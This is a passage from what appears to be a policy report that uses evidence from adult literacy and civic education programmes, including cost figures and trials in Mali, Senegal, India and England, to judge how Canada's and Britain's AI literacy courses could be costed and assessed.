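| Asia and the Pacific | $30 | $32 | 94% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | $61 | $83 | 73% |

Some organisations gave the same figure for both costs, which would mean that nobody had failed. The campaign found this implausible, but suggested that some teachers may refuse to regard any adult who takes part as a failure.

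Costs also vary with the size of a programme. *Counting the cost* (Yano, Linne and colleagues, 2021) analysed 14 programmes that had applied for UNESCO literacy prizes. Those with more than 5,000 learners spent an average of $34 per learner a year, and those with fewer than 500 spent $1,386. Large programmes can spread the cost of designing a course over more people. But three of the six small programmes were in Spain and Hungary, where wages are higher than in most of the other countries, so size explains only part of the difference.

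### What the low figures leave out

In Uganda, the REFLECT programme cost $4 to $5 per learner a year with volunteer teachers and $13 to $14 with paid ones. The lower figure doesn't include the value of the volunteers' unpaid time.

Relying on volunteers can also create expenses later. Indonesia needed 170,000 volunteers at any one time, and many left. Abadzi points out that replacing teachers and reteaching people who failed may use up what a programme saves on wages. Oxenham explains in *Effective literacy programmes* that paying teachers has its own risks for a government. Namibia's teachers first won a fee in line with primary school salaries, then payment for preparing lessons, and then annual rises. Ghana's government refused to pay wages and instead gave its volunteers torches, raincoats and Wellington boots. Those who stayed to the end could earn a bicycle or a sewing machine.

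Oxenham also breaks down a typical budget. About 58% goes on teaching materials and on training and paying teachers and their supervisors. Another 15% goes on offices, vehicles and other running costs, and 4% on monitoring, evaluation and research. Most of the rest goes on strengthening the organisations involved and on savings or business schemes for learners. A figure that covers only teaching can therefore leave out about 42% of the cost. In one group of programmes that Abadzi describes, the cost per participant ranged from $12 for teaching alone to $1,246 when course development, foreign consultants and travel were included.

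Learners' time rarely appears in these figures. Blunch considers it a small cost, because Ghana's classes met in the evening and people could still work during the day. But six hours a week for 21 months comes to about 540 hours. Even at 10 cents an hour, that time would be worth $54, more than either Ghanaian project in Abadzi's table spent per participant.

Many learners had also been to school as children. Abadzi argues that the cost of making them literate should include what that schooling cost. This is reasonable when comparing adult classes with primary schools, but less so when deciding whether to fund a new class, since the money for that schooling is already spent.

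Researchers have not agreed on which of these items to count. *Approaches to costing adult literacy programmes, especially in Africa* (2010) called for more general agreement. Until there is some, a programme may report a low cost per participant only because somebody else paid the teachers and their wages were not counted.

Abadzi found no clear relationship between what programmes spent and how many people gained a lasting skill. She suspects that in many programmes, cheap classes produce poor results, which then discourage funders from paying for better classes. Better-trained teachers would raise the cost per participant but might lower the cost per lasting learner.

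### The economic case for literacy courses

A course that costs $100 per lasting learner may still be good value if it raises people's incomes. Economists measure this with a rate of return, roughly the yearly gain from an investment as a percentage of its cost. A private rate compares learners' gains with their own costs, and a social rate also includes public spending.

Oxenham, in *Returns on Investment in Literacy in Training and Education for Adults*, reports rates from three World Bank studies:

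| Study | Private rate | Social rate |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, 1986 | 26% | Not given |
| Ghana, 1999, women | 43% | 18% |
| Ghana, 1999, men | 24% | 14% |
| Bangladesh, 2001 | 37% | Not given |

Oxenham concludes that adult literacy is as productive an investment as school or university, but Abadzi found no reliable rate of return for any of the World Bank's 1990s projects. She gives Indonesia's rate as 22%, the same as for the country's primary schools. The calculation she describes compared the growth of incomes with the growth of training costs, which is not how economists normally calculate a rate of return.

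The 37% for Bangladesh came from a household survey that estimated the return on a few years of primary school compared with none. The project's planners had no figure from literacy graduates and assumed that a literacy course was worth as much. Ghana's high rates are also hard to reconcile with a national survey in 1998 and 1999, which Oxenham notes found no definite gain in earnings from literacy learned outside school.

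Self-selection is another difficulty. Oxenham answers that if unusually energetic people join, the money is reaching those best able to use it. But such people might have earned more even without the course, in which case the estimates include gains it did not produce. Oxenham's stronger reply is that ordinary people can clearly learn, since three Indian campaigns enrolled nearly every adult in their areas who could not read, and most of them passed the official test. Even so, nearly ten years later many, perhaps most, of the successful learners had largely forgotten how to read.

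Blunch makes a broader case, based mainly on Ghana's national programme. In households where nobody had been to school, spending per person, which the researchers used as a stand-in for income, was 8.5% to 14% higher if someone had taken part. Mothers who took part lost fewer children, and the value of the lives saved exceeded the programme's cost in all but one version of the researchers' calculation. Women who took part in Nicaragua's 1980 campaign also lost fewer children, an effect similar to that of two years of school.

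Other studies report similar results, though not consistently. In Uganda, enrolment rose by 22% at government primary schools serving communities with literacy classes, and by 4% at other schools, but Oxenham also cites communities where school enrolment did not change. Managers at a Senegalese company estimated that its literacy programme had raised farmers' productivity by 6%.

The studies of child survival and household income did not assign people to classes at random. The researchers tried to adjust for differences between communities and between the people who joined and those who did not, but these adjustments depend on assumptions that are hard to test. Blunch accepts that rigorous evidence is scarce and recommends trials that choose villages at random and vary what the classes teach.

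Participants' literacy improved only modestly, so learning to read was probably not the main cause of the gains in Ghana. Blunch suggests that participants benefited from health lessons, job skills and meeting other people. If so, judging the programme by its cost per lasting learner understates its value, because a mother who forgets how to read may still remember how to keep her baby healthy. But health lessons alone might have achieved the same for less, as the child-care experiment in Andhra Pradesh suggests.

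An AI course may have side benefits, such as a better job or more confidence with computers. Assessors should report these separately, because they do not show that anyone has become better at overseeing AI.

### The Indian mother-literacy trial

Banerji, Berry and Shotland ran one of the few randomised trials of adult literacy that also compared costs. According to a World Bank blog post, trained volunteers in some villages offered mothers reading and maths classes for two hours a day, six days a week. In other villages, a paid worker visited each mother weekly with a worksheet for her and her child. Some villages had both programmes, and a control group had neither.

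Only 39% of mothers offered classes without home visits attended even once, compared with 7% in the control group. Some who stayed away saw little value in going. Offering classes raised mothers' average scores by 0.06 standard deviations in language and 0.12 in maths. Adding home visits raised the gains to 0.09 and 0.15.

These averages include the mothers who never attended. The gain for those who attended because of the offer was about three times as large. The larger figure is the right one for assessing what a class does for the people who attend, but a government deciding what to spend on a whole population should use the smaller one, because it has to pay for the offer whether or not people accept it.

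The researchers then worked out how much children's learning improved for every $100 spent. Of 15 other education programmes, 14 did better, and only a cash-payment scheme in Malawi did worse. This was a hard test for a programme aimed at mothers, and the researchers reasonably objected that it ignored other outcomes. The mothers had learned something themselves and become more involved in their children's schooling.

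During the trial, one state government adopted the materials and hired teachers to run the classes itself. The researchers called the result a failure. The state set up very few classes, and most lasted only a few days. The trial's costs would have been a very poor guide to the costs of a government programme.

Online AI courses avoid part of this problem, because a ministry can give everyone the same lessons it tested in a pilot. Canada's public course is more exposed to it, because the course will depend at first on community organisations to recruit people and run the sessions.

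### What England paid for basic skills

Teaching adults costs far more in rich countries. In the Global Campaign for Education survey, an Irish organisation reported $742 per learner, a Belgian one $1,423 and a Canadian one $2,646.

England's largest effort was Skills for Life, which began in 2001 and offered adults free courses in literacy, numeracy and English as a second language. The National Audit Office, which checks public spending, reported in 2008 that the government had spent about £5 billion by 2007 and that 5.7 million people had taken courses. That is nearly £900 per learner. In 2008, two years early, the government reached its target of 2.25 million adults gaining a qualification. Dividing the £5 billion by that number gives about £2,200 per qualified adult.

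Between national surveys in 2003 and 2011, the share of adults with literacy at Level 2, roughly the standard of a good pass in school exams at 16, rose from 44% to 57%. But the share with the weakest literacy hardly changed (16% to 15%), and the share with numeracy at Level 2 fell from 26% to 22%. The surveys covered the whole population, so they cannot isolate the effect of the courses. Numeracy might have fallen further without the courses, and some of the rise in literacy may have come from better-educated young people replacing older ones.

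Pamela Meadows and Hilary Metcalf studied the courses more directly by comparing college learners with similar adults who had not enrolled. After a year, the learners had higher self-esteem and were keener to go on learning, but were no more likely to have a job.

The UK government turned to numeracy again with Multiply, which ran from 2022 to 2025. Its budget of up to £559 million was meant to help about 500,000 adults, or around £1,100 each. Councils could spend the money on short courses in household budgeting or helping children with homework that did not have to lead to a qualification. Attendance would therefore be an even weaker guide to learning than under Skills for Life, which counted qualifications.

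### What a lasting learner might cost in Canada

Canada's National AI Literacy Initiative has a budget of C$13 million. If it reaches its target of a million students and 50,000 school teachers, it will cost C$12.38 per participant, a tiny fraction of Multiply's cost per participant. The table shows what each lasting learner would cost at three efficiency rates, which are illustrations and not forecasts.

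| Efficiency rate | Lasting learners | Cost per lasting learner |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 52,500 | C$248 |
| 12.5% | 131,250 | C$99 |
| 35% | 367,500 | C$35 |

Even C$248 per lasting learner would be cheap if the learner could pass a test like the five questions for citizens. But there is no evidence yet that a three-hour course can bring 5% of people to that standard, and if it brings none, the cost per lasting learner can't be calculated.

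The C$12 figure is also uncertain. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada said the C$13 million partnership would also help workers and the general public. Some of the money must therefore pay for the public course, which Amii (2026) scheduled for 4 December. If that share is large, the cost per student or teacher will be less than C$12, and any lasting learners among the public would reduce the average cost further.

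The target, however, is "up to" a million students. If only a quarter of the students and teachers take part, the programme will cost about C$50 per participant and, at an efficiency rate of 12.5%, C$396 per lasting learner. The target for teachers has already changed. In June 2026 the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) promised to train more than 3,000, but by September the goal was 50,000, which Amii expects to take until 2031.

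Amii also says that its existing network of 61 colleges and universities represents more than 900,000 students. Many of these students may never open the course. If officials counted every student in the network as "reached", the programme would seem close to its target before it had taught many people.

The budget leaves out some costs too. Amii had already developed much of the teaching that the initiative builds on, and colleges and community organisations will use their own staff. Each student will also spend three hours on the course. If an hour of their time is worth C$15, that adds C$45 per student, more than three times what the government plans to spend on each one.

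CanCode, another federal programme, gives a rough check on the price. In July, the Government of Canada (2026) announced C$30 million for CanCode to teach coding and AI to more than 1.1 million school students and teachers, or about C$27 each. The AI initiative costs less than half as much per person, but the two programmes teach different things to different people, so the lower price does not make it better value.

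One large advantage of online courses over literacy classes is that extra learners cost almost nothing. Village classes need another teacher for every 20 or 30 people, but a website can serve thousands more for little beyond the cost of computing and support. Suppose a course costs C$12 million to build and run, plus C$1 for each learner. The cost per learner would be C$121 with 100,000 learners, C$13 with a million and C$3.40 with five million.

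Recruiting more people reduces the cost per lasting learner only while the new recruits learn about as much as the earlier ones. If most of them click through the course to get a certificate, participation will rise but the number of lasting learners will barely change.

Helping existing learners to remember more could be a better use of money. Suppose that reminders and practice questions, costing C$2 per participant, raised the efficiency rate from 5% to 12.5%. The total cost would rise from C$13 million to C$15.1 million, but the cost per lasting learner would fall from C$248 to C$115. Nobody has shown that reminders would have such a large effect, so the organisers would need to send them to a random half of learners first and test both halves later.

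Such a test is affordable. If Canada spent 4% of its budget on monitoring and research, the share in Oxenham's typical literacy budget, it would have C$520,000. That should be enough to retest a few thousand learners and a comparison group who had not yet taken the course.

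## Testing whether learners hold government to account

A programme can teach people to read without teaching them to hold officials to account, and it can do the reverse. To test whether learners hold officials to account, an assessor has to find out whether they do things such as contact officials about problems, challenge leaders at public meetings or vote against politicians who perform badly.

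### Confidence and respect after literacy courses

Some of the most favourable figures come from Nepal. Oxenham reports a study that compared 107 women with no education with two groups who had taken literacy courses. Of the women who had taken a basic six-month course, 38% felt that their families now respected them more, as did 42% of those who had gone on to a further three-month course and 2% of those with no education. Half of the women who had taken both courses said they had become more confident about giving their opinions at home, compared with 4% of the women with no education.

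By 1998, Nepalese women who had improved their literacy had formed nearly 1,000 advocacy groups, according to studies sponsored by the US aid agency. Some groups confronted domestic violence and gambling in their villages, and others spoke out on national issues such as women's right to own property. Organising like this is much closer to oversight than a feeling of being respected is, though the number of groups does not show how many of these women would have organised without the courses.

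A 1990 study of four provinces in Burkina Faso found many newly literate men and women on almost all the economic and governing bodies of their villages. Oxenham gives no figure for how many had held such posts before, or how many of their neighbours did. Committees need someone to keep the minutes and the accounts, so learning to read may well have opened these posts to them, but villagers who already hoped for a post also had a good reason to enrol.

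In REFLECT, the method in which learners rate their own reading, groups draw maps and calendars of local problems, discuss possible solutions and learn the written words for the problems. Abadzi reports that reading later became optional and that less than a quarter of participants took it up. At the Indian sites, many women could write the words on their group's charts but could not decipher most of the letters. People often dropped out when lessons turned to individual letters. Participants still reported feeling empowered. The World Bank gave the project US$980,000, partly for evaluation, but there were no control groups or measurements from before the course, so Abadzi concluded that nobody could know whether it had the benefits people described.

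### Why these reports are weak evidence

Researchers usually asked about confidence once, after the course had ended. Learners had to remember how they used to feel, and many would have known which answer the interviewer hoped to hear. More than half of the Nepalese learners reported no gain, so not all of them were being polite. But even a little politeness would exaggerate the gap between the groups, because the women in the comparison group had not taken a course that they might feel obliged to praise.

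The gains may also be real but have little to do with reading. Abadzi suggests that people may feel stronger because they belong to a group, or because attending a class raises their standing in the village. If reading were the cause, the best readers should gain the most confidence, and people who forgot how to read should lose some of it. She found no analysis that had tested either prediction. The REFLECT groups, where many people felt empowered but few learned to read, fit the group explanation better.

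Researchers could test this by offering literacy classes in some villages and discussion groups that meet just as often in others. The answer matters for AI courses because someone who studies alone on a laptop gets the information without the group. Canada's public course could offer both the information and the group where community organisations run it.

### Senegal's literacy classes and public life

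In *Education, Civil Society, and Democracy*, Kuenzi (2003) looked at what people did as well as how they felt. She surveyed 1,484 adults in five regions of Senegal and compared those who had attended one of four non-formal education programmes with those who had not. Non-formal education is organised teaching outside the school system, in this case mainly literacy classes in local languages.

Some 58% of those who had attended said they had worked with others to solve a problem in their village, compared with 38% of those who had not. Kuenzi asked for examples, in case people were counting the literacy class itself, and all but one person gave another example. The most common was keeping the village clean, followed by problems with the water supply. These activities are useful, but they do not hold anyone in power to account.

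Contacting officials is a closer measure of whether learners hold government to account. After adjusting for schooling, income, age, sex and ethnic group, Kuenzi estimated that a rural woman had a 30% chance of having contacted an official about a community problem if she had attended no classes, and a 42% chance if she had attended for two years. The difference in voting was smaller. Her estimated chance of having voted in all the recent elections covered by the survey was 46% with no classes and 50% after two years. Kuenzi thinks that people overstated how often they voted.

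Years spent at ordinary school had almost no relationship with contacting officials about community problems, although schools teach reading too. Kuenzi's explanation is that people in adult classes meet others who are active in the village, and that organisers of other projects then recruit them. This further supports the idea that the group matters more than the reading. Schooling did increase people's interest in politics in Senegal, according to Larreguy and Liu's *When does education increase political participation?*, which used a major school reform to separate the effect of schooling from that of family background.

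Kuenzi tested for self-selection by comparing beginners with long-standing learners. Of the people who had taken no classes, 8% had done all six of the community activities she asked about, compared with 14% of those with up to a year of classes and 27% of those with two years. She argues that if the classes had simply attracted people who were already active, beginners would have been as active as the long-standing learners.

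This check is sensible but not conclusive, because the people with two years of classes were a different group from the beginners and may have stayed because they enjoyed public life. Kuenzi considers that unlikely, partly because some of those with less than a year of classes had completed a short programme rather than dropped out. But the survey interviewed each person only once, so it cannot show how the same people changed over time.

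### A civics course in Mali

A randomised experiment can deal with self-selection. Gottlieb (2012), in *Does raising voter expectations improve accountability?*, describes one in Mali, where rural districts called communes elect their own councils. More than a third of the people she surveyed did not know their commune had money to invest, and about half thought it could not afford even a well. She reasoned that voters who expect little from a council will not punish it for doing little.

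Gottlieb randomly chose 64 of 95 communes to receive a civics course. Malian instructors taught it in the local language, in weekly three-hour sessions. In half of the 64 communes, they gave two sessions on what the council had to provide, how much money it had and how democracy works. In the other half, they added a third session comparing the council's record with those of other communes. About 30 people attended in a typical village of 1,000. Three months later, researchers interviewed 5,560 people across all the communes. Many of them had not attended, so the results show how the course affected whole villages.

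The next local election was years away, so the interviewers asked about imaginary ones. In the first, people chose between a mayor who had built something every year and a challenger who only made promises. The interviewers then asked those who chose the mayor whether they would switch for a gift of money. The course made little difference to the share who said they would, which was about 24% in communes without it and 22% to 23% in communes with it. Among people who would switch, the average gift needed was about $8.30 without the course and $1.30 higher after three sessions, which is only weak evidence of a change.

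In the second imaginary election, one candidate had built a well as mayor and the other had held yearly public debates on the budget. The interviewers told some people that the well-builder shared their surname, which suggests kinship. In communes without the course, this raised the well-builder's support from 26% to 38%. After three sessions of the course, support was about the same without the shared surname (40%) as with it (38.5%). Gottlieb concludes that the longer course made people rely less on kinship and more on performance.

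But the candidate with the shared surname did equally well whether or not people had received the course. The difference appeared among people who heard nothing about kinship. If their commune had received the longer course, they were more likely to choose the well-builder and less likely to choose the mayor who had opened the budget to public debate. Building a well is a form of performance, but this is an odd result for a course meant to help people hold councils to account.

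Town meetings held in 33 of the communes after the course also provide a little evidence from real events. Observers who did not know which communes had received the course counted how often people challenged their leaders. They recorded an average of 4.1 challenges in communes without the course and 5.9 in communes with it. With so few meetings, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in nine.

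The councils may have become less open in response, since politicians who know that people are watching them more closely can either perform better or let people see less. Local leaders in communes with the course reported holding between four and five public meetings since it took place, compared with about seven elsewhere. This difference could also be due to chance, but Gottlieb had predicted the opposite.

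### How the course affected men and women

A follow-up paper, Gottlieb (2014), in *Why women participate less in civic activity*, looked at whether people took part in public affairs, for example by attending meetings or petitioning a leader. On average, the course made no difference. But this average concealed a rise among men and a fall among women:

| | Without the course | Change with the course |
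|---|---|---|
| Men who took part in at least one civic activity | 60% | Up 4.8 percentage points |
| Women who took part in at least one civic activity | 42% | Down 5.7 percentage points |

The gap between men and women therefore grew from 18 percentage points to about 28. Women's knowledge of local government improved, as men's did, so a failure to learn does not explain the wider gap. In interviews and group discussions, women described open and implied threats from male relatives and village elders. Gottlieb concludes that the course made it riskier for women to take part, because it drew attention to civic activity in places where men did not welcome women in public life.

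An ordinary questionnaire would have made the results look better. Gottlieb asked people how often they took part in civic activities, then asked them to describe each occasion, including the date, the issue and the number of people there. A village chief or commune official checked the descriptions. Of the people interviewed, 836 (15%) claimed to have been active but could not describe a single event. The course made this overstatement more common, probably because it taught people that good citizens take part. In communes without the course, a quarter of people said they had attended a civics course.

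Assessors of an AI course could use the same method. They could ask people for the date of each complaint, appeal or consultation reply they submitted, instead of asking whether they feel able to challenge an automated decision. They could then check a sample of the answers against the records of the bodies that received the submissions.

### Telling parents and voters how services perform

Giving people information alone has worked less well than the course in Mali. In Kenya, the Uwezo Initiative tested children's reading and arithmetic at home and told parents the results. The organisers hoped this would inspire parents to do something about their children's learning, according to Long's *Generating Citizen Activism*. They also gave parents materials on how to get more involved.

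Lieberman, Posner and Tsai (2014), in *Does Information Lead to More Active Citizenship?*, studied 550 households in 26 villages, matched so that those with and without the programme were similar. They found no discernible effect on what parents did, alone or with others. Without measurements from before the programme, they could have missed a small change, but they should have seen a large one.

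A mother who learned from the results that her daughter read badly might not have acted because she already knew, thought of it as the teacher's job, or doubted that the school would listen. Lieberman and colleagues set out the conditions they think information must meet before it changes behaviour, and recommend that researchers check each one. A test at the end of a course covers only the first part of that process.

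The largest test of voter information is a group of coordinated experiments called Metaketa I. Dunning, Grossman and colleagues planned seven randomised trials in six countries, using common measures so that they could combine the results (*Voter information campaigns and political accountability*, 2019). The campaigns gave voters information about their politicians' performance without favouring any party. In Uganda, voters received text messages about how well their local governments were run.

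Dunning and colleagues, who included Gottlieb, found no evidence overall that typical campaigns of this kind affect how people vote. This result deserves a lot of weight because the researchers committed to their analysis in advance and published the result even though it was disappointing. Some of their further analyses suggest circumstances in which a campaign might work better, but these were exploratory, so they are ideas for new trials more than findings.

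Longer, in-person civic education has produced more encouraging results, although the evidence is less rigorous. In 2001 and 2002, more than 70 Kenyan organisations held about 50,000 events, from lectures to puppet shows, to teach people about constitutional reform and the coming election. The Stanford Social Innovation Review reports that they had trained about 4.5 million people by the time of the vote. Gottlieb cites Finkel and Smith, who found that the teaching increased people's political knowledge and their inclination to take part, and that some learners passed on what they had learned to people they knew. Evaluators of a later Kenyan programme found that its participants lost less faith in democracy than others did after post-election violence. But people chose whether to take part, which may explain some of these results.

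### When information led to action

Gottlieb's review of earlier studies gives some idea of what makes information useful:

| Place | What people learned | What voters did |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | How much public money officials had misused | Fewer voted, and they did not clearly punish the politicians in office |
| Mexico | How much money the local government had, and how much it had spent | More voted, and they punished politicians who had left much of it unspent |
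| Brazil | Corruption charges against candidates | No effect |
| Brazil | Results of public audits that allowed comparison between politicians | They punished corrupt politicians more often |
| Delhi slums | What legislators were responsible for, with report cards on several candidates | More voted, and politicians who had performed better gained votes |

In the cases that worked, people could see both what a politician did and what that politician could have done. Voters who already believe that all politicians are corrupt learn little from hearing that theirs is, and may not vote. Gottlieb chose this explanation after seeing the results, and the Mexican researchers did not interpret their own findings this way. Her experiment gives it some support, because voting choices changed more clearly after the longer course, which included comparisons with other communes. But that course also had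 an extra session, so the additional teaching time could be the reason.

A course that teaches only that AI systems can be biased, or that companies cut corners, resembles the first Mexican case. The course might do more good by showing people a council that publishes a list of the AI systems it uses and lets residents appeal against those systems' decisions. People elsewhere could then ask why their own council does not do the same.

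Voters also need a real choice. In Mali, the course clearly raised people's expectations only where no single party controlled the council, though Gottlieb had not planned this comparison. This condition is harder to meet for advanced AI, because voters cannot remove the head of a company. They have to act through regulators, courts or elected representatives, and a course would need to teach them how.

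People are more willing to act if they expect others to join them. The three-session course raised the price of a vote in communes where most villages had received it, and had no clear effect where only a minority had. The communes with wider coverage were also smaller, which may partly explain the difference, although the result held when Gottlieb adjusted for size. People who take an online course are scattered across a country and rarely know who else has taken it. Offering one to many residents of a single town shortly before a council decision would be closer to the conditions in which the Mali course had an effect.

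Finally, taking part has to be safe. Women in Mali had the knowledge but faced threats if they used it in public. Gottlieb points to other research in which letting people contact politicians by text message, which is more private, narrowed the gap between men and women. In Afghanistan, rules requiring women's involvement in elections and village councils increased their participation. An employee who learns on an AI course that her company's hiring system is unfair may need protection from dismissal more than further teaching.

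### Campaigns that taught loyalty

Critics of mass campaigns object that governments have used them to win supporters, and Cuba's 1961 campaign is a clear case. The first lesson in its reading book taught the vowels with OEA, the Spanish initials of the Organization of American States, which Castro's government regarded as a tool of the United States. The government allowed no rival parties to compete for learners' votes and no independent press to print their complaints. Officials counted how many people had learned to read, but did not measure whether those people were more willing to criticise the government afterwards.

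Defenders reply that no teaching is politically neutral. The Brazilian educator Paulo Freire, whose ideas inspired REFLECT, argued that adults should learn to read by examining the causes of their own poverty, and that lessons that avoid politics help keep things as they are. Earlier governments also made a political choice when they left the rural poor unable to read. In the same tradition, Boughton holds that campaigns draw their power from movements for equality. A movement that people believe in can bring millions of them into public life, which evening classes run by a ministry seldom do.

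The defenders also point out that people who can read are not limited to what their first teacher gave them. Nicaragua's 1980 campaign used reading materials that celebrated the Sandinista revolution, yet voters removed the Sandinistas in a competitive election in 1990. The lessons evidently did not guarantee loyalty. They may not have made people more critical either, since years of war and economic collapse had given Nicaraguans plenty of other reasons to want a change.

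Both sides are partly right, because campaigns can bring excluded people into public life and still discourage them from questioning whoever is in charge. Graff and Arnove note that people have for centuries linked literacy with control as well as with progress. They favour "critical literacy", which helps people understand the forces that affect their lives and act on them, and argue that learners need roles in which to use their skills. In Cuba, new readers could take part in the revolution's organisations but had no lawful way to replace its leaders.

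AI courses in Britain and Canada are far milder, and people who take them can vote, protest and read a free press. But there is a similar conflict of interest, because technology companies supply many of the British courses and both governments want people to use AI more. Such a course might teach people to use a product well without telling them how to complain about it. An assessor can check whether the course materials explain how to appeal against an automated decision and describe what critics say about the government's AI policy.

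Gottlieb doubted that politicians would volunteer to teach voters how to judge them. In Mali, the national ministry helped develop a course about local councils, whose elections mattered less to it. If the same reasoning applies to AI, lessons on oversight would be better written by a parliament, a public broadcaster or an independent regulator than by the department responsible for promoting AI or the companies that sell it.

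## Testing whether understanding AI changes what people want done about it

The Canadian government sees low AI literacy as one of the main obstacles to adoption. It expects people who understand AI better to trust and use it more. Someone who fears advanced AI may instead expect them to demand stricter controls. Both assume that those who disagree with them lack the facts.

Researchers call this assumption the deficit model. It gained ground in the 1980s, when surveys showed that Americans and Europeans knew little textbook science, and scientists and governments worried that the public was turning against it. According to the model, people oppose nuclear power or genetic engineering out of ignorance, superstition and fear, and would adopt the experts' view if they understood the science. If the model is right, an AI course will move opinion in a predictable direction; otherwise, a government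 could teach people well and still face as much opposition as before.

### What surveys about science found

*Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) tested the model using 193 national surveys from 40 countries, most of them from the 1990s and early 2000s. Interviewers gave people a short quiz, with true-or-false statements such as "lasers work by focusing sound waves", and asked what they thought of science. The paper estimated how closely people's opinions followed their quiz scores, after adjusting for age, sex and education.

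Better-informed people were slightly more favourable. The average link was 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In practical terms, a person who knew more science than 84% of otherwise similar people would probably be more favourable than only about 53% of them. The link also varied with the subject, as these figures from their estimates show:

| Subject of the quiz | Subject of the opinions | Link |
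|---|---|---|
| General science | Science in general | 0.14 |
| General science | Nuclear power | 0.12 |
| General science | Genetically modified food | 0.03 |
| General science | Environmental science | −0.03 |
| Biology and genetics | Genetically modified food | 0.07 |

Teaching people general science would probably not have won many of them over to genetically modified food. Knowledge of genetics predicted opinions about it better than general scientific knowledge did, but still only weakly.

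One of the questions behind the negative figure for environmental science asked whether science would solve environmental problems "with little change to our way of life". A person could doubt that because they understood the problems, so the figure may not mean that better-informed people disliked science. Similarly, someone who doubts a company's promises after finishing an AI course may still have understood the course.

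All these figures are correlations. Learning about science may make people like it, but people who already like science may also learn more about it. Allum and colleagues deliberately offered no causal explanation.

### When better-informed people disagree more

An average can also hide people moving in opposite directions. *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs* (Drummond and Fischhoff, 2017) examined opinions on six scientific topics in a national survey of Americans. On stem cell research, the Big Bang, human evolution and climate change, views differed by political or religious identity, and they differed more among people with more education or scientific knowledge.

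Studies find that conservatives who score higher on science tests are less concerned about climate change, while liberals who score higher are more concerned. The two effects partly cancel out. According to *The polarizing impact of numeracy, economic literacy, and science literacy*, a large American survey by Kahan and colleagues found only a weak overall link between scientific literacy and concern about the climate.

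Knowledgeable people may be better at defending what their side believes. But earlier studies found the same widening gap among people who only thought they knew a lot, so Drummond and Fischhoff suggest that confidence may matter too. If so, a course that raises confidence faster than knowledge could harden people's opinions without improving them.

The gap over genetically modified food and nanotechnology was no wider among people who knew more. Both have caused controversy, but neither has become part of the wider religious and political conflict in the United States. The effect of an AI course may therefore depend on when people take it. If support for AI regulation becomes a sign of party loyalty, well-informed voters could be further apart than poorly informed ones.

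These results are also correlations, so they do not show that giving people facts drives them apart, and the climate figures come from only 141 people. *Contested science* looked at how people's beliefs changed after they saw evidence and found that few became more extreme in the direction they already leaned, about 12% for climate change and 9% for nanotechnology. The gap between educated liberals and conservatives may build up over years of listening to different politicians and friends, and a short course is unlikely to cause it or remove it.

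Trust predicted acceptance of scientific findings more consistently than knowledge did. On all six topics, Americans who trusted the scientific community more were more likely to accept its findings, and education made no clear difference to this link. Something similar may apply to AI. Das and colleagues cite research across 47 countries in which people's willingness to rely on AI was closely linked to their confidence in the institutions that develop, use and regulate it. Explaining what a regulator does in a course cannot make the regulator more trustworthy.

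### What knowledge may do for an opinion

Knowledge still matters, even though the deficit model is weak. Sturgis and Allum (2004), in *Science in society*, tested the model alongside a rival approach that stresses the social setting in which people meet science, and found that knowledge was still clearly important. Bauer, Allum and Miller (2007), in *What can we learn from 25 years of PUS survey research?*, agreed that critics were right to challenge a common belief among experts, but thought the argument had also confused matters.

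Knowledge may affect how consistent or strong people's opinions are more than which side they take. Allum and colleagues describe a British study from 1995 in which better-informed people gave more consistent answers to related questions about science. In another British study, people who knew a lot about agricultural biotechnology included both strong supporters and strong opponents.

Political scientists have found for decades that people who know more about politics tend to hold opinions that fit together and change less from one survey to the next. If the same is true of AI, democratic oversight would benefit, because a representative can do little with an opinion that voters may drop within a month.

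But the cause is uncertain here too, because people who know a lot about politics also tend to be good at following arguments, and that ability may explain much of their consistency. Among Americans with weak verbal skills, those who take in more political news often have less consistent opinions, perhaps because they pick up conflicting messages without noticing the conflict. An AI course that packs ten policy debates into 90 minutes could have the same effect on people who read poorly. Working through one debate carefully might help them more.

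An assessor can measure consistency fairly easily. For example, someone might agree both that the government should be able to block the release of a dangerous AI model and that companies alone should decide when to release their models. These answers conflict, so at least one needs more thought. If fewer people contradict themselves after a course, the course has probably helped them, whichever side they take.

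The assessor could measure how stable people's views are by asking the same questions twice, a month apart. People should change their minds when they hear a better argument, so the assessor would also need to ask why any answers had changed.

### Lower AI literacy and greater willingness to use AI

In seven studies, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found that people who knew less about AI tended to be keener to use it (*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*). They measured most participants' knowledge with multiple-choice tests instead of self-ratings, which avoids one of the main weaknesses of research on AI literacy. Most people expect the opposite result. When the researchers asked 36 executives at a European insurance company which customers they would target with AI products, all 36 chose the more knowledgeable ones.

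In a study of 1,006 adults chosen to resemble the US population, participants said whether they would prefer a person or an AI system to do five tasks, such as making up a funny story or suggesting what to do on a date. People who got ten more questions right out of 25 leaned about one point further towards the human on a seven-point scale. In another study, students with lower scores were more willing to let a chatbot help with or complete their written assignments.

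Tully and colleagues explain this by a sense of magic. People who do not know how AI works are more amazed to see it do something that seems to need human feeling or humour, and this makes them want to use it. For tasks that did not seem to need human qualities, people who knew more about AI were keener to use it than those who knew less. So people who knew more were more selective about AI but did not reject it altogether.

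Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, has since narrowed one of the seven results by reanalysing the original data, in which 401 people reported how often they had used five kinds of AI tool in the previous six months. Inouzhe Valdes confirmed that people with lower scores used the tools more overall, then separated writing assistants such as ChatGPT from the other four kinds, which included image generators and health apps.

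| Type of tool | Never used it, among people with very low scores | Never used it, among people with very high scores |
|---|---|---|
| Writing assistants | 27% | 35% |
| The other four kinds | 50% | 82% |

These are estimates from a statistical model, and the difference for writing assistants could easily be due to chance. But it became statistically significant when Inouzhe Valdes used the original study's adjustments, so the link for chatbots seems weak and unstable rather than absent. The clearer finding is that people with lower scores had tried a wider range of unfamiliar AI products.

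Stephen Downes, in *AI Is for the Ignorant*, reasonably objected that everything depends on how the researchers define AI literacy. Their longer test covers how AI works, where people encounter it, good practice and regulation, so somebody who uses AI skilfully at work could still score badly.

Tully and colleagues also measured what people knew without teaching them anything. They suggest that efforts to demystify AI may reduce its appeal, but their studies cannot show that a course would have this effect. The Israeli survey mentioned earlier, in which people who knew more about AI in society trusted generative AI less, has the same limitation.

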